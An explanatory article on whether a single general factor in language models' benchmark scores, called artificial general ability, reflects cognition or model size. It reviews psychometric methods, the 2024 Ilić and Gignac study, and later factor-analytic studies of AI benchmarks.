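# Artificial general ability: whether one factor behind AI benchmark scores reflects cognition or model size

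## General factors in human testing and in language models

Artificial general ability (AGA) is a single statistical factor in language models' test scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even in subjects as different as algebra and medical genetics, and the factor summarizes this tendency as one number for each model. The method comes from the study of human intelligence. Ilić (2023) applied it to two public tables of test results in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, and Ilić and Gignac gave the factor its current name a year later. Researchers disagree about whether it reflects something like a cognitive ability or mostly the size of the models.

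A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text, usually to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that change during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The 1,232 models in the larger of Ilić's two tables ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, with a median of 13 billion.

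A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method, which lets anyone compare models. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice. The widely used MMLU covers 57 subjects, including international law, virology and high-school mathematics. In Hellaswag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scenario. One item in Winogrande describes a man who moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to make space, and the model must decide which of the two places is small. The score is normally the percentage of correct answers, and with four options, guessing earns about 25%. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) likens a collection of benchmarks to the subtests of an IQ test, with models in place of the people who take it.

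### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of how strongly different talents are correlated. Some of his best data came from a preparatory school of fewer than forty boys. He had their examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and his own measurements of how well they could distinguish tones of nearly the same pitch. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French. The lowest was 0.40, surprisingly between the two musical measures, musical talent and pitch discrimination.

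Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because they all draw, in varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function". He did not discuss the nature of this function in his paper, and wrote that this conclusion needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it as a general principle.

When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Gignac and Szodorai put the mean correlation among human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor is a single statistical variable on which every test in a set loads positively, and the one in human mental tests is called g. It typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores according to figures that Ilić and Gignac cite, or 35 to 50% according to Gignac and Szodorai. The mean correlation and the share of variance are nearly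 the same when all the tests load about equally on the factor.

### From correlations to a factor

Factor analysis, which Spearman began, turns a table of correlations into an account of what the tests have in common. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, set out the model for any number of factors. With a single factor, and in simplified notation, it is:

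x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one test taker's scores, each rescaled so that the average across all test takers is 0 and the variance is 1. The test taker's standing on the factor is f, L is the list of loadings, one for each test, and e is the part of each score that the factor does not account for. With only one factor, a loading is the correlation between a test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.

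Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, explain that the remainder e consists of specific variance, which is systematic but unique to one test, and random measurement error. The model assumes that the remainders correlate neither with the factor nor with each other, so any two tests can correlate only through f. The correlation between two tests therefore equals the product of their loadings.

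That rule is enough to extract a factor by hand. Suppose that tests A and B correlate at 0.72, A and C at 0.63, and B and C at 0.56. Call the loadings a, b and c. Then ab = 0.72, ac = 0.63 and bc = 0.56. Multiplying ab by ac and dividing by bc leaves only a²:

a² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

So a is 0.9, which makes b 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8 and c 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The squared loadings are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. Their average is 0.65, so the factor accounts for about 65% of the total variance in the three tests.

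Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly, so a good fit with three tests is only weak evidence for a general factor. With a fourth test, the model can fail to fit. If test D has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54 with A, 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. Suppose C and D actually correlate at 0.60. The general factor accounts for 0.42 of that. The remaining 0.18 is perhaps there because C and D are both mathematics tests and the others are not.

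### Group factors and the hierarchy of abilities

A group factor is one that some, but not all, tests in a set share. Spearman found something similar in 1904, when he compared two Latin test papers with two French ones. He calculated that what the Latin papers had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French papers had in common. The other 26% was specific to each language.

In a bifactor model, each test may reflect both the general factor and a separate group factor, and none of the factors correlate with one another. In the four-test example, C and D would keep their general loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 and could also have group loadings of 0.6 and 0.3, whose product is the missing 0.18. With only two tests in the group, many other pairs of loadings with the same product would fit equally well. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model for language models.

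The alternative is a higher-order model, in which the general factor affects test scores only through the group factors. Gignac and Szodorai see no comprehensive evidence favouring either model for human abilities.

The best-known scheme of human abilities comes in both versions. It is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which bears the names of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels:

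- Narrow abilities at the base, such as induction, reading comprehension and working memory.
- Broad abilities in the middle. Gignac and Szodorai count 17 of them in a 2018 review. The ones that matter most for language models are fluid reasoning (Gf), domain-specific knowledge (Gkn), reading and writing (Grw) and quantitative knowledge (Gq).
- The general factor, g, at the top.

Broad abilities correlate with one another at roughly 0.60 to 0.65, which allows for a general factor, g, above them. Some psychologists, including Horn, preferred to treat the broad abilities as correlated without adding g.

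In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) review evidence that fluid reasoning is the broad ability most strongly tied to the general factor, g, and that in some analyses the two are indistinguishable. Among individual tests, however, tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, often have the highest loadings on g, so a high loading is poor evidence that a test measures reasoning.

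### Factors and principal components

Some studies of benchmarks use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), for example, defines the general factor of language models as the first principal component of their test scores, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variance. Preacher and MacCallum stress that a component mixes the variance that tests share with the variance specific to each test, including random error. Factor analysis estimates the two separately.

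Component analysis and factor analysis differ only slightly in procedure. Both start from the table of correlations between tests, which has 1s on the diagonal because every test correlates perfectly with itself. Component analysis keeps the 1s and is designed to account for them. Factor analysis replaces each 1 with an estimate of the variance that the test shares with the others, and is designed to account for the correlations off the diagonal.

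For tests A, B and C, the first principal component has loadings of about 0.90, 0.88 and 0.83, compared with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the factor. The loading for C, the weakest test, increases the most. The component captures 76% of the variance, while the factor captures 65%. Multiplying two tests' component loadings no longer gives the correlation between them. For B and C, the product is 0.73, but the actual correlation is 0.56.

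How much this matters depends on the number of tests. de Winter and Dodou give a formula for the simple case in which p tests all have the same loading, l, on one factor:

component loading = √(l² + (1 − l²) / p)

A factor loading of 0.8 becomes a component loading of 0.87 with three tests but only 0.82 with twelve. The shrinking gap helps explain why Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying g, could run both analyses on the same data and report never finding "more than an iota of difference". Components also have the practical advantage that the data determine each test taker's component score exactly, whereas more than one set of factor scores can fit the same data.

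The percentage of variance from a component analysis of four or five benchmarks is not directly comparable with one from a factor analysis of a dozen. The same is true of human tests. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the typical share for the first component, a little above the usual range for the general factor, and using component analysis would raise the figure.

### Two meanings of general intelligence

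"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a level of ability. Gignac and Szodorai find that the most common definitions set that level at human intelligence. Krakauer cites a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that requires an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive skills and its proficiency in them.

Psychologists who study mental tests use "general intelligence" to mean a pattern of correlations across a population, or whatever produces that pattern. The strength of the pattern does not show how capable the population is. A hundred poor models could show a very strong general factor if the less poor ones were better at nearly everything. A single model could not show one, however capable it was, because a correlation needs more than one case. If every model scored full marks on every benchmark, there would be no differences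 to correlate and so no general factor. Ilić cites studies in which a general factor accounts for about 35% of the variance in the performance of mice and 47% in that of non-human primates, but these percentages do not imply that mice are nearly as intelligent as people.

Gignac and Szodorai propose that AI researchers adopt the psychometric meaning and define AGI as the variance that AI systems' performances share across a diverse range of tasks and more than one modality, such as verbal and spatial. This would make the two fields' usage consistent, but it would give a new meaning to a term that most people already use for a threshold. Gignac and Szodorai accept that AGI, defined this way, might be found among quite weak systems.

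The word "ability" in "artificial general ability" was a cautious choice. Ilić's 2023 paper used the term "general intelligence factor" and the letter g. Ilić and Gignac dropped both for language models in their 2024 paper, citing the narrowness of their tests. All twelve benchmarks were essentially verbal and none measured spatial ability, while general intelligence as Gignac and Szodorai had defined it should appear in both verbal and spatial tests. Ilić and Gignac add that similar tests correlate more strongly than varied ones, which may have inflated their factor.

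Ilić and Gignac also left open whether their factor represents general intelligence or "merely artificial general achievement". Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals, and they count success on studied material as achievement. They argue that much of what language models display is artificial achievement, because developers often train the models on content like that of the tests. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 paper uses the term "artificial general ability" (AGA), which doesn't commit them to either interpretation, but Krakauer expands the initials as "Artificial General Achievement".

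### Summary or cause

Psychologists use g for two things that they try to keep distinct. Psychometric g is the statistical variable that the analysis produces. Psychological g, as Krakauer calls it, is a theoretical construct, something in the mind or brain that would explain why the tests correlate. Sarraf and colleagues describe the contrast as one between formative and reflective variables. A formative variable is a summary that researchers build from the indicators, as economists build a price index from prices, and it has no influence on the indicators. A reflective variable is a common cause of the indicators, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on all the thermometers in it.

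The equation x = Lf + e treats f as a cause of the scores, but the correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 would yield the same loadings whether f was a real property of the test takers or a convenient average. Under several theories, a positive manifold arises without any single cause. Even Jensen held that g is not a psychological process, because a process can operate in one person, whereas g appears only in the differences between people. He nonetheless thought that some general feature of the nervous system, such as the number of neurons or the speed at which they conduct signals, must underlie those differences.

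The correlations between benchmark scores are enough to treat artificial general ability (AGA) as a summary of language models' performance. AGA can be a cause only if models differ in some property that raises or lowers performance on all the benchmarks together. One candidate is parameter count, which is published for most openly released models, so researchers can compare it directly with the factor scores.

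## The 2024 study that reported artificial general ability

Ilić and Gignac expected language models' test scores, like people's, to show a positive manifold and to divide, below the general factor, into four of the broad abilities in the CHC model. The positive manifold was stronger than in people, but the four abilities did not appear, so Ilić and Gignac searched for another statistical model that would fit the data.

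### Models and tests

The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face published benchmark results for openly available models. There were 3,862 models on 8 March 2024, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Many were near-copies of one another, because developers often retrain a published model slightly and submit the result under a new name. Near-copies score similarly on every test, so counting them separately repeats the same evidence and can inflate the correlations between tests.

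Ilić and Gignac tried three ways of removing models that were too similar to others. They based their main results on the strictest, which discarded 85% of the models and left 591. According to Kearns, they combined clustering algorithms, which group similar cases, with subjective criteria.

The 2024 study used twelve tests, three for each hypothesised ability. Nine came from MMLU, and several of these were composites of questions from more than one MMLU subject.

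| Hypothesised ability | Test | Questions | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Hellaswag | 10,042 | 72% |
| | GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 1,319 | 18% |
| | Elementary mathematics, reasoning questions | 51 | 33% |
| Domain-specific knowledge | Law, business ethics and philosophy | 532 | 51% |
| | Health | 719 | 50% |
| | Miscellaneous facts | 1,217 | 51% |
| Reading and writing | European history | 44 | 61% |
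| | US history | 48 | 65% |
| | Winogrande | 1,267 | 74% |
| Quantitative knowledge | Statistics, algebra and econometrics | 53 | 43% |
| | Elementary mathematics | 41 | 31% |
| | Elementary and high-school mathematics | 29 | 33% |

Before testing their hypotheses, Ilić and Gignac dropped every question that did not correlate positively with the total score on its test. Designers of human tests do the same, because a question that strong test takers get wrong as often as weak ones may be ambiguous or have a mistake in the answer key. Dropping such questions removes noise, which tends to make the correlations between tests higher than they would be for the original benchmarks. It does not force different tests to correlate, since each question is compared only with its own test.

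### The correlations

All 66 correlations among the twelve tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. Their mean was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests.

The three knowledge composites correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were in practice the same test. This redundancy raised the mean only slightly. Keeping just one composite would lower it to 0.68, and also dropping one of the two history tests, which correlated with each other at 0.97, would lower it to 0.67.

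The heavy use of MMLU could also inflate the correlations, since questions with the same format and scoring method could correlate for that reason alone. The published correlations show little sign of this. The mean correlation is 0.74 among the nine MMLU tests and 0.71 between those nine and the three tests from other benchmarks.

The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same MMLU subject. Ilić and Gignac used one set to measure fluid reasoning and the other to measure quantitative knowledge. Both tests were short, and half the models scored below about 31% on the first and 29% on the second, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Unreliable scores lower a correlation, but correcting for their reported reliabilities (0.74 and 0.87) raises this one only to about 0.44, so the choice of questions within a subject evidently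 mattered too.

The distribution of the scores probably raised many of the other correlations. On the five history and knowledge tests, the models seem to have formed two clusters, one near the guessing level and one far above it. The evidence is the scores' excess kurtosis, a statistic that is −1.2 for a perfectly flat distribution and −2 when half the cases have one score and half have another. It was between −1.47 and −1.64 for these tests. When scores cluster this way, a high correlation largely reflects the gap between the clusters, and the correlation within either cluster could be much lower. The figure of 0.73 therefore applies to the mix of models on the leaderboard in early 2024 and may not hold for a narrower range of models.

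### The search for a factor model

The hypothesised higher-order model placed the general factor above the four broad abilities. It split the variance of each broad ability into a part that the general factor accounts for and a residual. The estimated residual variance was significantly negative for two of the four abilities. A variance is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so Ilić and Gignac abandoned the model.

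Ilić and Gignac then used exploratory factor analysis. Kearns explains that an exploratory model estimates the loading of every test on every factor, whereas in a confirmatory model the researcher fixes some loadings at zero in advance. To decide how many factors to extract, Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it captures more variance than random data would produce. The result was one factor, although they note that the method gives the wrong number in about a quarter of cases.

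The one-factor and two-factor models both fitted poorly. In the two-factor model, Hellaswag had a loading of 1.07 on the first factor. Loadings above 1 are possible when factors correlate, but Ilić and Gignac took this one as a sign that the solution was unstable. The two factors correlated at 0.78, which suggested a strong general factor behind both.

Ilić and Gignac finally accepted a bifactor model. All twelve tests loaded on the general factor, artificial general ability (AGA), and the knowledge and reading tests also shared a group factor. The model included three correlated residuals. A correlated residual allows two tests to share something that no factor accounts for, much like a group factor for just two tests. One was for Hellaswag and Winogrande, which correlated at 0.95, and another was for the two history tests. They added the third, between two of the mathematics tests, after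 consulting modification indices, which estimate how much freeing one more parameter would improve the model's fit.

### How well the final model fitted

A factor model implies a particular correlation between every pair of tests, and fit indices measure how far the actual correlations differ from the implied ones. The basic measure is chi-squared (χ²). If a model is exactly right, its χ² should be close to its degrees of freedom (df), the number of independent ways the data could contradict it. The bifactor model had a χ² of 250.42 with 44 df, so it was not exactly right. Few models of real test scores pass this test in large samples, and researchers usually rely on indices of approximate fit.

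One of these is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the sample size N:

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))) = √(206.42 / (44 × 590)) = 0.089

The comparative fit index (CFI) is the proportion by which a model reduces the misfit of a baseline model in which no tests correlate, so a CFI of 0.984 means a reduction of 98.4%. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalises models with more free parameters. It was 0.814 for the one-factor model, 0.870 for the two-factor model and 0.977 for the bifactor model. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical difference between an actual correlation and the one the model implies, so lower values are better. It was 0.025.

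Three of the four indices were good by the usual standards, but the RMSEA exceeded the limit of 0.08 that Ilić and Gignac had set. They accepted the model anyway because the SRMR was so low and because simulations suggest that RMSEA is too sensitive to correlated residuals that a model leaves out. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that some pairs of tests had something in common that the model did not account for. Kearns treats an RMSEA of up to 0.10 as acceptable, while Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, call values between 0.08 and 0.10 "mediocre".

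A more serious concern is that Ilić and Gignac used the same 591 AI models to find the bifactor model and to measure its fit. A statistical model that researchers adjust to one data set usually fits that data set better than it fits new data. They also report their main results for the two less strict selections of AI models, but these came from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent tests.

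The rise in TLI from 0.814 to 0.977 also does not show how much the group factor improved the fit, because the bifactor model added three correlated residuals to the one-factor model along with the group factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) analyzed six other benchmarks and reached a good fit with a single factor and no group factor after adding four residual correlations in the same way.

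Bifactor models also tend to fit well whether or not they are correct. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) reported 166 comparisons on human test batteries, and the bifactor model fit better in more than 90% of them. Kan and colleagues investigated why by simulating scores on an adult IQ test. Some of the simulated data had no general factor, and the correlations arose because abilities influenced one another directly. The bifactor model still consistently fit better than the higher-order model. But when the higher-order model was correct, the standard comparisons usually identified it, so the fit indices themselves did not seem to be biased.

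Little of this weakens the finding of a strong general factor, which was already visible in the correlations and the two-factor solution. The group factor and the exact percentages depend much more on the search.

### The strength of the general factor

The tests' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, with a mean of 0.81. The composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance (the mean of the squared loadings), compared with 40 to 50% in people. The group factor for knowledge and reading was weaker, with a mean loading of 0.50.

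Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This is the proportion of the variance in the total score, the sum of all the tests, that comes from the general factor. Bell, Chalmers and Flora (2024), in *The Impact of Measurement Model Misspecification on Coefficient Omega Estimates*, give the formula:

omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

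The general factor's share of the variance in the total score is normally higher than its average share in the individual tests. When the scores are added together, the general factor affects all of them in the same direction, while the influences specific to each test partly cancel out.

If all the tests have equal weight and a variance of 1, the published figures give an omega of about 0.87 rather than 0.94. The twelve loadings have a mean of 0.81, so they add up to about 9.7, and the square of that is about 94. The variance of the tests' sum is 12 plus twice the sum of the 66 correlations, or about 108. Dividing 94 by 108 gives 0.87. A total of raw percentages would give more weight to tests with a wider spread of scores, so its omega could be somewhat different.

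Either value means that the total score mostly reflects the general factor, but the choice between them affects the comparison with people. Ilić and Gignac put the usual human value in the mid to high 0.80s and describe theirs as higher. A value of 0.87 would be within that range.

Bell and colleagues used simulations to test how inaccurate estimates of omega hierarchical become when the bifactor model is wrong. The estimates were only slightly too high when the data came from a higher-order model or from a one-factor model with correlated residuals. But the researchers warn that a bifactor model can fit well even when it is wrong, and cite a study in which it fitted a large proportion of data sets with random patterns.

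### Why the factor was stronger than in people

Ilić and Gignac's main explanation is reliability, the proportion of the variance in test scores that is not random error. Their tests had a median reliability of 0.97. The manual of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, reports a mean of 0.88 for its subtests, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. Language models do not get tired, lose concentration or have bad days as people do. They can also answer thousands of questions, and longer tests are usually more reliable.

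Reliability can explain only part of the difference. If human tests were as reliable as these benchmarks, their mean correlation would rise from 0.45–0.50 to about 0.50–0.55, assuming the manual's figure for their current reliability. If their current reliability is instead 0.75, the mean correlation would rise to about 0.58–0.65, still below 0.73.

Test length was not the main reason for the high reliability either, because the models differed so much that even a short test could rank them well. The European history test had only 44 questions but a reliability of 0.96. On a test of that length, a model that would get 60% right in the long run would typically be off by about 7 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the models' scores was 29 points. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025), which also used 591 models, reports reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 for versions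 of Hellaswag, Winogrande and GSM8K with about 60 questions each. In a similar check, Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.63 among their six shortest tests, lower than 0.73 but still higher than in people.

Ilić and Gignac also considered the narrow range of the tests, which was why they named the factor cautiously. The tests left out spatial reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed. They point out, however, that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, which are fairly similar to one another, have a mean correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60.

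This comparison makes it unlikely that verbal content alone produced the high correlations. Ilić and Gignac could not check whether a broader set of tests would yield an equally strong factor, because the leaderboard had no spatial or memory tests.

They reply that they had already removed most of the duplicate models, and argue that the remaining 591 differed enough to count as separate cases, in ways such as training time, training objective and how they split text into fragments. However, models that perform differently can still descend from the same original, so removing near-copies does not make the rest independent.

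### The relationship with model size

Parameter counts were available for 579 of the models. Ilić and Gignac left out the two largest, with 180 billion and 238 billion parameters, as outliers. Among the other 577, the correlation between parameter count and the general factor was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.59). The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.62.

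The rank correlation was higher partly because the relationship was curved. Factor scores rose steeply between 100 million and about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose again slowly beyond 30 billion. This shape is expected if performance depends on the ratio between model sizes, since going from 1 to 10 billion parameters is a tenfold increase, while going from 70 to 80 billion is only a 14% increase. Taking the logarithm of parameter count would allow for this, but Ilić and Gignac used the count itself. The upper part of the curve is less certain, because half the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

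Ilić and Gignac write that parameter count accounted for approximately 25% of the variance in the general factor, but their own results imply a higher figure. The linear correlation was 0.54, which corresponds to 29% of the variance. Fitting a curve accounted for a further 6 percentage points, or about 35% in all. Kearns repeats the 25% figure while arguing that factors of this kind often stand in for model size. Even 35% leaves most of the variance unexplained, so these correlations are not enough to establish that argument.

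The group factor for knowledge and reading had a different relationship with model size. Its ordinary correlation with parameter count was only 0.11, but the rank correlation was 0.42. Scores rose with size up to about 10 to 15 billion parameters, then fluctuated and declined slightly. Above 45 billion parameters, scores were essentially unrelated to size.

Ilić and Gignac attribute the diminishing returns to the amount of training data. They cite research which found that developers make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. A larger model trained on no more data than a smaller one may therefore gain little. They could not test this explanation because too few developers had published the necessary details about training data, architecture or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). They examined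 only one possible cause of the general factor, parameter count.

### Ilić and Gignac's conclusions

Ilić and Gignac concluded that language models' scores show a positive manifold and a strong general factor. They suggested that the factor might reflect a common efficiency in processing information and solving problems. They compared the role of parameter count to that of neuron density in animals' brains, and added that connections and organisation also matter.

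The researchers were cautious about the abilities below the general factor. Knowledge and reading are also hard to separate in people, and correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that the researchers cite. They found no separate factor for fluid reasoning, but did not take this as evidence that fluid reasoning and the general factor are the same, because they considered their tests of fluid reasoning "at best, acceptable".

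In discussing whether language models are intelligent at all, the 2024 study drew on an earlier debate. After IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a harder challenge, in which experts would write a new set of IQ tests for a computer. At the first level, programmers could supply extra data and algorithms. At the second, the computer could use only the programs it already had, and only success there would count as true intelligence.

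Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may have met the second level to some extent, because developers know not to train models on the tests. But this can still happen, since benchmark questions circulate widely online. Kearns cites studies in which models scored unrealistically high by memorising benchmark questions from their training data.

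## Whether other models and tests also yield one factor

In the 2023 preprint, Ilić found an even stronger general factor than in the 2024 study. One of the two data sets was an earlier version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 1,232 models and scores mostly for separate MMLU subjects. The other covered 88 models tested on GLUE, an older collection of English-language tasks such as recognising whether two sentences are paraphrases. In both, a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variance. The factor correlated at 0.49 with parameter count.

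The general factor accounted for only 66% of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's 2024 paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Part of the drop comes from the paper's bifactor model, which attributed some of the shared variance to a group factor for knowledge and reading. A single factor would have accounted for roughly 73% of the variance in the 2024 scores, in line with their mean correlation.

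The choice of tests probably explains much of the rest. In the 2024 study, the five mathematical tests had a mean correlation of 0.64 with one another, while the other seven, which covered knowledge, reading and common sense, had a mean correlation of 0.91. For the same 591 models, a general factor would therefore account for about 91% of the variance on the seven tests and about 64% on the five. Most MMLU subjects test knowledge, so a table that lists them separately is more like the group of seven.

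Near-copies of models probably mattered less. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, although even the largest set left out more than a thousand near-copies.

### Choosing the number of factors

In the preprint, a standard statistical test suggested two factors for the leaderboard data, but Ilić kept one. Researchers often have to choose the number of factors themselves because different rules for setting it give different results.

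Most of the rules use eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that a principal component captures, in units of one test's variance, so the eigenvalues for a set of tests add up to the number of tests. For tests A, B and C, whose correlations were 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27. The first component therefore captures 2.28 / 3, or 76%, of the total variance.

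Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor captures more variance than a single test has. But random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1, because some columns of a table correlate by chance. These chance correlations are larger when there are fewer models.

Parallel analysis corrects for this. John Horn, one of the psychologists behind the CHC model, introduced it in 1965. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. Starting with the largest eigenvalue, the researcher keeps factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues of the same rank.

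Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied parallel analysis to scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. All correlations between benchmarks were positive. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the threshold of 1.79 from random data, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the analysis retained one factor. The first principal component captured 79% of the variance.

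When the first factor is this strong, it is hard for a second to pass the test. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, so the other eleven components had only 2.47 between them, and the second would have needed almost two-thirds of that to reach 1.57. A real group factor shared by three or four benchmarks could easily fail the test. This may be why parallel analysis also gave one factor in the 2024 study, even though the one-factor model fitted poorly.

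Zhu found some further structure in the data with a different kind of test. Four of the benchmarks measured paid professional work or tasks that take many steps and require tools, and Zhu predicted the scores on each from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance. Three factors accounted for 81%, a small improvement but larger than chance would explain. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

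Other recent studies show how much the count depends on the data and the rule:

- In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three.
- Krakauer used five benchmarks and 19 models, and the first component captured 90% of the variance. That left a total of only 0.5 for the other four eigenvalues, so Kaiser's rule could not have given a second factor.

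The number of factors also depends on what a researcher counts as a factor. The one-factor model in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* relied on residual correlations. The researchers note that GPQA and MMLU-Pro overlap beyond the general factor because both require specialised knowledge. Another researcher could have called that shared knowledge a small group factor.

### Three factors in 29 models

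Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in scores from HELM, a collection of tasks including question answering, summarisation, sentiment analysis and several kinds of reasoning. They dropped tasks that had too many missing scores, had no clear cognitive basis or nearly duplicated another task, which left 27. The 29 models they analysed ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters.

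The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. A few correlations were negative, such as −0.25 between judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering questions from a law-school admission test.

Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against its complexity. They interpreted the three factors as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Question answering and summarisation mostly loaded on comprehension. The language modelling tasks mainly measured how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Mathematics and abstract pattern-matching loaded on reasoning.

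The three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance, but the fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found nearly the same three groups of tasks, but the method could not make up for the narrow selection of models.

A few unusual models had a large influence on the factors. They were InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made by training versions of GPT-3 further to follow instructions. Two of them scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning and account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in those scores. Only one other model scored above 1. The smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for more than half of the variance in those scores.

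This kind of training, called instruction tuning, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language modelling factor. Burnell and colleagues explain that it shifts the aim of training from predicting text to giving the user a suitable response. Their separate factors may therefore partly reflect how developers had trained a few models in 2022. The logarithm of parameter count correlated positively with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling.

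There could still be a general factor above these three, because factors can correlate just as tests do. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and the latter two correlated at 0.22. If each correlation is again the product of two loadings, the loadings on the general factor are about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. Comprehension would then be almost the same as the general factor.

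These loadings are rough because they rest on only three correlations, the weakest of which has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.53. The correlations between the tasks are better evidence. The 27 tasks have a mean correlation of 0.56, so the sum of their standardised scores captures about 58% of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least that much. Burnell and colleagues described the level below a possible general factor but did not test for the general factor itself, so their result is compatible with Ilić and Gignac's.

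### Eight factors in 60 models

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. About two-fifths of the tasks required the model to write an answer, such as a summary or a reply in a dialogue, and another language model graded these answers. The researchers named each factor after the tasks with the highest loadings on it. The names include long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning.

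The higher number comes partly from the variety of tasks and partly from the method. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule together with a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this shape, since random numbers for 60 models and 44 tasks would produce about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis might have kept fewer than eight factors.

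Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them. If some models were better at nearly everything, this tendency would have to appear as loadings spread across several of the eight factors. The researchers describe eight as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and do not claim that it is the one correct number.

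### Neuropsychological tests

Most of these studies used whatever tests were already on a leaderboard. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed standard benchmarks and then gave ten models a different kind of test.

The ten standard benchmarks came from Artificial Analysis, with scores for 156 models. They included graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, programming, reasoning over long documents and work in a computer terminal. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

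This range of tasks is wider than in the 2024 study, so a similar mix of multiple-choice questions cannot fully explain the general factor. But Haznitrama and colleagues do not report how well the one-factor model fitted, and adding a group factor, for example for programming, might have improved the fit. Their study and Zhu's also use data from the same leaderboard and share several benchmarks, so the results are not independent.

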